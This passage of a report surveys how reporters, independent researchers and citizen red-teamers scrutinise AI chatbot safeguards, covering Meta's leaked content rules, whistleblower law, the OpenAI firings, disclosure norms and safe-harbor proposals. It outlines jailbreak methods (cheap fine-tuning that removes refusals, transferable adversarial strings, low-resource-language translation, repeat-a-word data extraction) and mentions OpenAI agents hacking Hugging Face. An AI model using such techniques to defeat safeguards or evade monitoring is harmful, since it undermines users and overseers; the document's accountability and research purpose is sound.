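Reporters then have to confirm that the document is genuine and find out what status it had. An engineer's unapproved draft is weak evidence of company policy. Names of approvers, dates and version numbers help, as does a second source who worked under the rules. Reporters also look for a later version, since the company may already have dropped the worst passage.

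Giving a company the right of reply is riskier with an internal document than with a product test, because forwarding the document may expose the source. Companies can give each employee a slightly different copy or hide identifying marks in the file, so reporters often retype or describe the passages instead. The company can then confirm the document, deny it or refuse to discuss it, a choice it doesn't have with a test. If it confirms the document, that is stronger evidence of authenticity than any analysis the newsroom could do.

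American law protects publication fairly well, but it does not extend the same protection to the source. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the press could publish truthful information of public concern that someone else had obtained illegally, as long as the journalists had no part in obtaining it.

### Reuters and Meta's chatbot rules

On August 14, 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, quotes the rule that drew the most attention, which allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual."

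In the document's examples, a chatbot could tell a shirtless eight-year-old that "every inch of you is a masterpiece", but it couldn't describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other rules allowed it to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people or, with a disclaimer, a false story about a living member of the British royal family.

According to the document Reuters obtained, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and admitted that enforcement had been uneven.

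The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with teenagers. The document suggested that, for romantic talk at least, the chatbots were following the rules, whereas readers of the earlier report could have blamed a filter that sometimes failed. The audits promised in the White House accord check whether controls are "operating as intended", so an auditor who measured Meta's chatbots against the document's standards in early 2025 could have approved a flirtatious reply to a child.

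The document couldn't show how often such conversations took place. According to the document, its examples weren't necessarily "ideal or even preferable" outputs, so permitted replies might have been rare. Only product tests or Meta's own logs could have shown how common they were.

Meta removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senator Markey's office wrote that Meta didn't revise the rules until the report made them public. The timing is slightly wrong, but the letter also links the change to Reuters' reporting. Stone said Meta hadn't revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and Meta declined to provide the new version, so outsiders have only the company's word that the rule is gone. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after publication, and by the end of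 the month Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

Horwitz had covered Meta for years. In 2021, he broke the story of the Facebook Papers, a large leak of the company's internal documents, as Hendrix (2025) recalls in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*. In November 2025, Reuters published another story based on internal documents, about Meta's income from scam advertisements. Horwitz and his colleague Engen Tham won a Pulitzer Prize for this body of reporting (The Pulitzer Prizes, *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Employees are more likely to trust a reporter who has protected earlier sources, so a newsroom that wants documents from AI companies may have to keep a reporter on the subject for years.

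### What insiders risk

Almost everyone who works at a frontier developer signs a confidentiality agreement. An employee who gives a reporter a document can be fired and sued, and may struggle to find another job in a small industry. Much of their pay may also be in company stock. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them within days.

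California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these people. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

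The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may exclude a contractor who rates chatbot replies or an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. It also covers reports only to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate, which leaves out journalists and outside evaluators. Someone with a copy of rules like Meta's would also struggle to show a catastrophic risk, however bad the rules were.

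The act requires the largest developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A journalist who learns of a problem can therefore ask whether anyone reported it through the channel and when the board learned of it.

Federal law protects only certain disclosures by whistleblowers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act shields people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Securities law protects reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which helps if a company has misled investors about its safeguards. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of AI security vulnerabilities and of dangers that a company has failed to address,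 and would stop companies from using contracts to waive that protection. As introduced, the bill covers reports to regulators, Congress and supervisors, but it too excludes disclosures to the press.

An employee who wants to disclose something would therefore benefit from talking to a lawyer before a reporter. Reporting first to an agency or company channel covered by whistleblower protections creates a dated record, and a journalist can later ask the agency or company how it responded. People who go directly to the press rely mostly on the reporter to protect them by keeping their names secret.

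### The dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report this, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the dismissals on October 1, saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that they had allegedly shared confidential material with an outside AI safety organization, but does not identify who made the allegation.

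The researchers gave their own account on October 8. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face that summer. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI told him it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He said he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

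Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations. He took this as an accusation that he leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that remaining staff would be afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outsiders. In a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee, they urged the company to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns about OpenAI's latest model.

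OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns, and that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety groups.

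Both sides say the stated reason was the handling of information, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether this was the real motive. Korbak knows firsthand what OpenAI told him, but he is inferring the motive. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't share without harming the people concerned. But its statement didn't quote the policies or describe any of the messages, so readers can't weigh that evidence. The messages to METR would resolve much of the dispute. METR has copies, but confidentiality may keep it from discussing them.

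Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI announced further work with METR in November, so it hasn't pulled back outright. Wang's warning about frightened colleagues is harder to check because people who decide not to speak leave no record.

SB 53 might only partly help the researchers. Sharing information with METR isn't a protected report. Warning managers about monitoring could be protected if a court accepted that losing the monitoring posed a specific and substantial danger. Courts have had little chance to interpret that phrase.

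In 2024, OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that nobody outside the company knew what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said his alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. This suggests that staff who consult outsiders need written permission that sets out what they may share, though two episodes don't prove a policy of punishing critics.

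### How a reader can spot weak reporting

Many outlets that covered CNN's test quoted DeepSeek's sign-off to a user asking about rifles: "Happy (and safe) shooting!" The quotation is accurate and appalling, but it is one reply from one chatbot. It shows that the failure can happen, but readers need the failure rate and the number of replies tested to judge how often it does. Gizmodo cautioned that the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigor, which many reports did not mention.

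*Fake Friend*, CCDH's earlier investigation of ChatGPT, offers both kinds of evidence. In slides for a European event on child safety, Kaun (2026), who works for CCDH, describes how researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. One account received advice on cutting "safely" after two minutes and a suicide plan after 65 minutes. The researchers also repeated their questions on a large scale to get a rate. According to PBS, the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations itself.

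The rates are harder to use than they look:

| CCDH investigation | What the figure counts | Share judged harmful |
|---|---|---|
| *Fake Friend* (2025), as the AP reported it | 1,200 ChatGPT responses | More than half |
| *Fake Friend* (2025), in Kaun's slides | Prompts on mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse | 43% |
| *The Illusion of AI Safety* (2025) | Responses from GPT-5 and from GPT-4 | 53% and 43% |
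| *Killer Apps* (2026), the test with CNN | Responses from ten chatbots that gave usable help | About 75% |
| *Safety Not Found* (2026) | ChatGPT responses to simulated children | 41%, or 82% with simple tricks |

The first two rows give different figures for the same investigation. One counts responses and the other counts prompts, which may explain the difference, or one figure may be wrong. Readers also can't conclude from the table that ChatGPT improved from 53% to 41% between 2025 and 2026, because the questions and the product had changed. A reporter comparing the two years would need both sets of questions and the model versions.

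The last figure also shows how an announcement can turn into news. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) closely follows the group's press release and misnames the group the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". The article doesn't give the number of responses, the model version, the test dates or a reply from OpenAI. The findings may be sound, but the article offers no evidence beyond the group's own claims. Reporters make the same mistake in a company's favor when they write that it "has fixed" a flaw based only on the company's word.

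CCDH is open about wanting new rules. In slides, Kaun calls for the European Union to regulate large chatbots more strictly, and the group says its research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. An advocacy group may choose the hardest questions to support its case, just as a company may choose the easiest. A newsroom working with an advocacy group can offset this by scoring the replies itself and publishing all the questions.

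### Conflicts of interest in the press

Many publishers now do business with the companies they cover. Reuters agreed in October 2024 to license its news for use in Meta's chatbot. CNN signed a similar deal with Meta in December 2025, the month its test of Meta AI ended. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, has a deal with OpenAI that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The AP has had a deal with OpenAI since 2023.

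Other publishers are suing AI companies, including The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and the Journal's publisher, which sued Perplexity in 2024. A publisher has a reason to welcome bad news about a company it is suing and to go easy on one that pays to license its work.

Neither kind of tie has stopped tough coverage. Reuters exposed the rules of a company that was paying it, CNN ranked Meta AI near the bottom, and the Journal first reported the OpenAI dismissals. But readers can't see the stories that editors decided weren't worth the trouble. An article should disclose any deal or lawsuit in the text, as the AP usually does when it writes about OpenAI. A reader who finds no disclosure can quickly search for the publisher's name together with the company's.

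Groups that work with newsrooms have conflicts of interest too. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which gave ChatGPT for Teens its lowest rating, takes money from the makers of some products it reviews. Common Sense Media (2026), its parent organization, discloses this in the institute's assessment of Google Search and says funders have no control over the results. Google Search also received the lowest rating, which is some evidence for that claim.

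### Training and grants

Few newsrooms have a reporter who can both design a test and read a system card, and some funders are trying to change that. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism runs a fellowship that teaches reporters how AI works and places them in newsrooms for most of a year. Its 2025 round paid early-career fellows about $50,000. A Tarbell fellow wrote a Verge article about the CNN test, which The Verge Today copied under the title *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* (2026).

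The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit unconnected to the Pulitzer Prizes, has offered AI Accountability Fellowships of up to $20,000 to reporters who stay in their own newsrooms or work freelance. It also runs the AI Spotlight Series, which trains general reporters, specialists and editors. Editors need the training as much as reporters do because they write the headlines and decide whether to publish a percentage without its denominator.

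These grants raise the same question as the licensing deals. Tarbell's funders have included the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, and a company that a fellow criticizes may well point this out. As a safeguard, the newsroom usually edits the work and the funder doesn't see it before publication. The newsroom should also name the funder in the article.

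A grant of $20,000 could pay for a careful test of one product, including clinicians or other specialists to score the replies. It might not cover a second round six months later, and editors seldom find a repeat test interesting enough to fund. A funder could include the second round in the original grant and require the newsroom to publish the result even if the company has fixed the problem.

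## How independent researchers get access and report flaws

Researchers at universities and nonprofits can study one safeguard for years, while newsrooms usually move on once a story is out. Researchers can also publish their methods so that others can check the results. But no developer has hired them, so they depend on what companies offer the public, agree to lend them, or are legally required to hand over.

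### Five levels of access

| Access | What a researcher can do | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Use the website or app as a customer does | How the whole product, filters included, treated the accounts tested |
| The programming interface (API) | Send thousands of requests by software, often to a named version | How often a model fails under set conditions, though the product may behave differently |
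| A research program | Use free credits, and sometimes deeper access, for an approved project | The same on a larger scale, or more if the company shows internals |
| Open weights | Download the model, inspect it and alter it | How the model works and how easily someone can remove its refusals, but not how a company's own service performs |
| Legally compelled data | Study records the company would otherwise keep private | What happened to real users, within the data requested |

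Researchers can run some tests through the API that they can't run in a chat window. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's customization service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples. The training cost less than 20 cents, and afterward the model answered many dangerous requests that it would previously have refused.

Researchers who download a model can study it without the risk that a company will close their account or update the model partway through. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that much outside research concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly for this reason. Findings from open models sometimes carry over to closed ones. In 2023, a team that included Zico Kolter, now chair of OpenAI's safety committee, used open models to find strings of odd text that made a chatbot comply when added to a forbidden request.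 Many of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, though much less often on Claude. The team had to test the strings on each product to find out whether they worked there.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the published terms of research access programs at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers as of December 2025. None of the programs offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial providers disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. Applicants would benefit from getting those rules in writing before they start.

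### Data that European law can compel

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act can give researchers access to records that they could not get through testing. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, often Ireland. If the regulator approves, it requires the company to provide the data.

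The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to minors or public health, or how well the company's measures, including its safeguards, reduce those risks. Applicants must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A company can object that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it must propose an alternative.

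Applications opened in October 2025. A separate provision lets researchers, including those at nonprofits, collect public data on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access.

Article 40 applies to some chatbots through the services that contain them. The Commission has designated both X, which includes Grok, and Google Search, which includes Google's AI summaries. In January 2026 it began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Under Article 40, a researcher could ask, for example, how often Google's summaries answered searches about suicide without showing a crisis line. Users' private conversations would be much harder to obtain because privacy law protects them.

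A standalone chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. Early in 2026, the Commission was still considering whether to designate ChatGPT, so applicants can check its public list for the current status. A designation might cover only the search feature, which would leave out most of what people discuss with ChatGPT.

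### How terms of service deter testing

A company's usage policy lists what people may not do with its AI, and its terms of service let it sue people who break the policy or close their accounts. To find out whether a model will write hate speech, a researcher has to ask the model to write it, which the policy usually forbids.

Longpre and colleagues knew of public-interest researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Without warning or explanation, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator closely copied existing images. Because Midjourney gave no refunds, replacement accounts soon cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. A suspension can also stop a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same account.

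Researchers also worry about being sued under two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorized access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. Companies in other industries have threatened security researchers with legal action under such laws. In February 2024, OpenAI accused the New York Times of hacking ChatGPT to gather evidence for the newspaper's copyright suit.

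It is hard to measure how much research these threats prevent. Longpre and colleagues warned, based on informal conversations among themselves and with other testers, that uncertainty may lead researchers to choose milder tests or share their findings only with close contacts. These testers wanted the rules changed, which may have biased their impressions, but the sample also left out anyone the threats had scared away from the work altogether, so it may understate the problem.

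### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A safe harbor is a promise or law that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to offer one.

In the legal part, a company promises not to sue anyone who follows its published rules for reporting flaws. It treats their testing as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. Researchers report flaws promptly, stay away from other people's data, avoid disrupting the service and keep details confidential for an agreed period. The company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time under their own policies.

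A company that promises not to sue researchers can still close their accounts, so the proposal also has a technical part. In one version, universities or nonprofits vet researchers and give them access, and each institution is responsible for any misuse under its name. In the other, the company runs a transparent appeals process and restores accounts that it suspended over legitimate research. The first version is the proposal's preferred option because the company doesn't choose the researchers. However, a company could still pick friendly institutions as partners.

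Neither part protects anyone from criminal charges, which only governments can rule out. The U.S. Department of Justice partly did so in 2022, when it told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. It wrote that policy with security flaws in mind, so a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may fall outside it.

### Who has adopted it

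OpenAI acted first, extending its existing safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft, although the exact scope remained unclear. The safe harbor may cover a university laboratory but not a parents' group running the same test. OpenAI's usage policies still prohibited "unsolicited safety testing" in 2025, as Common Sense Media told the Senate.

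In January 2026, HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. It protects testers only if the company whose system they are testing has adopted it, so they have to check each company's page.

The EU has gone furthest with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to give some outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for testing or publishing, if the evaluators follow conditions much like those of the 2024 proposal. A company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter,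 and Meta refused. But the promise covers only evaluators whom a company has accepted under its own published criteria, so someone testing from an ordinary account may not be protected.

American law has changed much less. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on bias and other harms in generative AI from section 1201. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from terms of service and account bans, which an exemption wouldn't remove. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but not outside testers. The term "safe harbor" can also be confusing, because some bills use it to mean shielding AI developers from liability.

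### The case for outside testing and the risk of abuse

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, gives three arguments for evaluation by outsiders. The first is scale. Thousands of people are willing to look for risks, and no company could hire that many. Having so many people look helps only if someone can sort the useful reports from the rest.

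The second argument is that developers' staff come from a fairly narrow range of places and backgrounds, and they miss problems that others would notice. In 2023, for instance, researchers at Brown University translated forbidden requests into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried several of these languages could get GPT-4 to comply with 79% of the requests, compared with under 1% in English.

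The third is independence from the developer's money and contracts. A report by Bommasani and colleagues concludes that outside evaluators need a safe harbor. Bommasani also co-wrote the 2024 proposal for one, so the report's support isn't really independent. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

A malicious user could also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which someone can check afterward. A person who sold a jailbreak or used it to harass someone would have broken the rules and could still face a lawsuit or prosecution. This seems a good answer as far as legal protection is concerned. A chatbot's terms of service rarely deter criminals, so waiving them for honest testers gives criminals very little.

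The technical part is riskier because a company may have to decide whether to close an account before it knows what the person intends. If someone claims to be a biologist but wants a weapon, suing her after leaving her account open won't undo the harm. Having a university vouch for researchers reduces this risk, but it also excludes freelancers and community groups, who supply much of the diversity that the California report values. A reasonable compromise would be to vet testers for the few most dangerous subjects and rely on appeals for everything else.

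### From finding a flaw to publishing it

Researchers who find a flaw have to tell those who can fix it without helping those who might exploit it. Software security has about 30 years of experience with this. Tester and company agree on a period for repairs, and the tester publishes when it ends. For an AI flaw, the steps are:

1. Reproduce the failure, estimate how often it happens and keep full records, including whether it occurred inside another company's product.
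2. Check whether it is legal and safe to keep the evidence or send it to anyone.
3. Work out who is affected, including other developers.
4. Send each of them the report with a planned publication date, and mention anything that is already public.
5. Answer questions, then test again when a company says it has fixed the flaw.
6. Publish the finding, the dates and the company's response, without details that would still help someone cause harm.

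In July 2023, researchers discovered that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published 90 days later, on November 28. That is the usual period in software security, but it may be far too long for a filter that engineers can change overnight and too short for a flaw that requires retraining. Without a fixed date, however, a company could keep a finding private indefinitely by saying it was still working on a repair.

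Testers and companies may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behavior outside the model's intended purpose and scope, as stated by those who made or deployed it. A company could use that definition to dismiss a report about behavior it had deliberately allowed, such as the romantic chats with children that Meta's rules once permitted. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes anything that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The broader definition suits public assessment better, although it leaves more room for argument about what an implicit policy is.

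Finding the right place to send a report is hard. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting channels run by developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found that many AI researchers didn't know these channels existed. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Most channels had a field only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box, even though developers said they also need the version, the means of access and the location. Only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public, which recipients also need to know.

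*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Shayne Longpre, proposed a standard AI flaw report with rules of conduct for testers. It also called on companies to accept reports of every kind of flaw and protect the people who send them, and recommended a shared center to pass reports to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an open-source tool that puts some of this into practice. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool then shows only the relevant questions, up to 30, of which six are required. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

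The team consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked security researchers to report real flaws through early versions of the form. Those sessions improved the form, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### Flaws that several developers share

The odd strings of text that Kolter's team found worked on products from several companies. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors, so a researcher who tells only one company may leave the others exposed. She also has to give every company the same publication date. Otherwise, the first company to announce a fix could reveal the flaw to attackers while its competitors' products are still vulnerable.

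The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has long handled software flaws that affect many companies, and it now accepts AI flaws too. A researcher who finds a flaw affecting several developers, but has no contacts at them, can ask the center to coordinate disclosure. The developers' suppliers and customers may also need to know. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of an image model that readily produces synthetic child abuse imagery. The suppliers of its training data should check what they provided for real abuse images, and companies whose apps use the model should test those apps.

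### Details too dangerous to print

Child sexual abuse material needs separate treatment because possessing or sending it can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw, and a company's safe harbor can't change that. Only one of the 12 channels included guidance on reporting it. FLARE-AI refers people who want to report it to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material itself. Researchers shouldn't try to generate it, and anyone who comes across it by accident should stop, avoid copying it and get legal advice on how to report it.

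The general nature of a flaw involving weapons or serious cyberattacks is usually safe to publish, especially if researchers have already demonstrated the flaw in other models. Bommasani and colleagues would share the specifics first with those who can fix the problem. A researcher can also demonstrate the technique on a forbidden but harmless request, such as one for insults about a fictional character. This shows that the attack gets past the refusals, though not that the model can provide dangerous information.

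So readers don't have to take her word for the rest, she can ask a government institute or the CERT center to repeat the attack and publicly confirm the result. She can also publish a cryptographic hash of her full records, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. If the records become safe to release years later, readers can check them against the hash.

### Research that tests documents

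Researchers can check what companies promise in writing without an account or permission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies in which 12 companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each of the 780 scores, the team published a supporting quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can dispute specific scores.

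Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve their policies considerably by adopting what competitors already do. Governance had the widest gap, with a median of 20% against a possible 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

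These percentages depend heavily on how the benchmark's criteria were chosen and weighted. SaferAI staff helped write the risk management framework behind the criteria, and a different group might have made other choices. The scores also measure whether a commitment is written down, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it, so a careful company with a short policy could score lower than a careless one with a long policy.

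The wording still matters because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. A company that says it "may consider" pausing development has promised almost nothing, so it would be hard to fine. The law could even encourage vagueness, but public scoring discourages it because a vague policy earns a low score. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Anyone can check for this by saving each version of a policy and comparing it with the next.

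Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more broadly, scoring developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators that cover how they build their models, what risks the models pose and how people use them. The 2024 edition scored 14 developers using reports they submitted. Bommasani and colleagues report that the developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for measures to reduce them and 15% for effects on society.

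The average score was 58 out of 100 in 2024 and fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers had changed many of the indicators in between, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became that much more secretive. Comparing companies within the 2025 edition is more reliable. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business. It doesn't show that IBM's models are safer, because a company gets credit for disclosing a safeguard even if the safeguard is weak. The index is therefore most useful for identifying what information researchers still need to request.

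### Who controls the resources for testing

Even researchers with legal protection and a good method need computers, data, money and access to a model. Adan and colleagues examined who controls these resources and who designs the tests. They studied 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa from 2022 to 2025, along with three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. They sorted the arrangements into four configurations:

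| Configuration | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example | African projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly others | Others | Kenya's institute wrote tasks for a test that Singapore ran | 4 |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | Masakhane, an African research community, designed a test but relied on free credits from OpenAI | 5 |
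| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI in Uganda tested speech recognition on computers paid for by a grant | 3 |
| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office ran tests that other institutes had designed | 0 |

African evaluators who designed a test but didn't control its resources were at most partly independent. Masakhane published freely, but OpenAI could have withdrawn the credits, and several co-authors worked at OpenAI. Only two projects rated high on independence. One was Sunbird's, and the other came from South African universities that analyzed the sentiment of more than 115,000 tweets using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. The universities had no dedicated funding, so control doesn't always require a large budget. Hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans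 for a study run in Barcelona. The study needed only one ordinary graphics card, but the African sites had no documented part in the design or analysis.

The government tests followed a similar pattern. In the February 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute labeled and analyzed replies in Kiswahili. By July, it was writing ten tasks of its own on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but they were run on Singapore's platform and scored with Singapore's methods. The reports don't record Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Because Canada is a wealthy country, this suggests that national wealth isn't the whole explanation.

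This division of work can affect the results. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyan reviewers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools.

The study relies on public documents, which may leave out some of the participants' work, and Kenya and Canada may have been happy with their roles. Part of the main finding also follows from the definitions, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Some of the projects dealt with speech recognition, medical imaging or the sentiment of tweets, and provide little direct evidence about the safeguards of frontier models. The finding that taking part doesn't confer control is still well supported, since the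 published record of the July exercise credits Kenyans as co-authors but doesn't show that they had a right to rerun the tests they helped build.

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and get direct access to the models. Partners would put the length of access and the renewal terms in writing, let each participant publish separately, and let them all keep using the data and tools afterward. None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all the minimum conditions in AEF-1, the standard for independent evaluation, though Adan and colleagues note that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

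## How citizen bodies judge and test safeguards

Citizen bodies can find failures that experts overlook, and they can help decide how much risk the public should accept. The first task requires people who know a language, a place or a way of using chatbots that the developer's staff don't know, while the second requires a fair cross-section of the people who will live with the risk. Testing might show that a chatbot mishandles 4% of conversations about self-harm, but people have to judge whether that rate is low enough.

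At present, AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much harm is acceptable. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may be right that some harm is worth accepting, but knowing how to build a model doesn't make him a better judge than a parent of how much harm to accept.

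Measuring a risk also involves choices about values. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that measurement choices shape what counts as a risk and how severe it seems. Her colleague Alex Givens gave the example of New York City, which requires audits of automated hiring tools for bias by race, ethnicity or sex. When advocates asked why the law left out disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. Citizens therefore have reason to want a say in what testers measure, as well as in what happens afterward.

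### Public testing at DEF CON

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. AI companies usually do it in private, but 2,244 people did it in public in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House account, describes this as the first public event of its kind. People tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

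Anyone at DEF CON could join the queue for a laptop. KQED met a community college student who had come for the challenge. Participants had 50 minutes to attempt tasks from a list, such as getting a chatbot to produce political misinformation, and earned points for each success the judges accepted. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* counts more than 17,000 conversations on 21 topics over two and a half days, or about eight per person.

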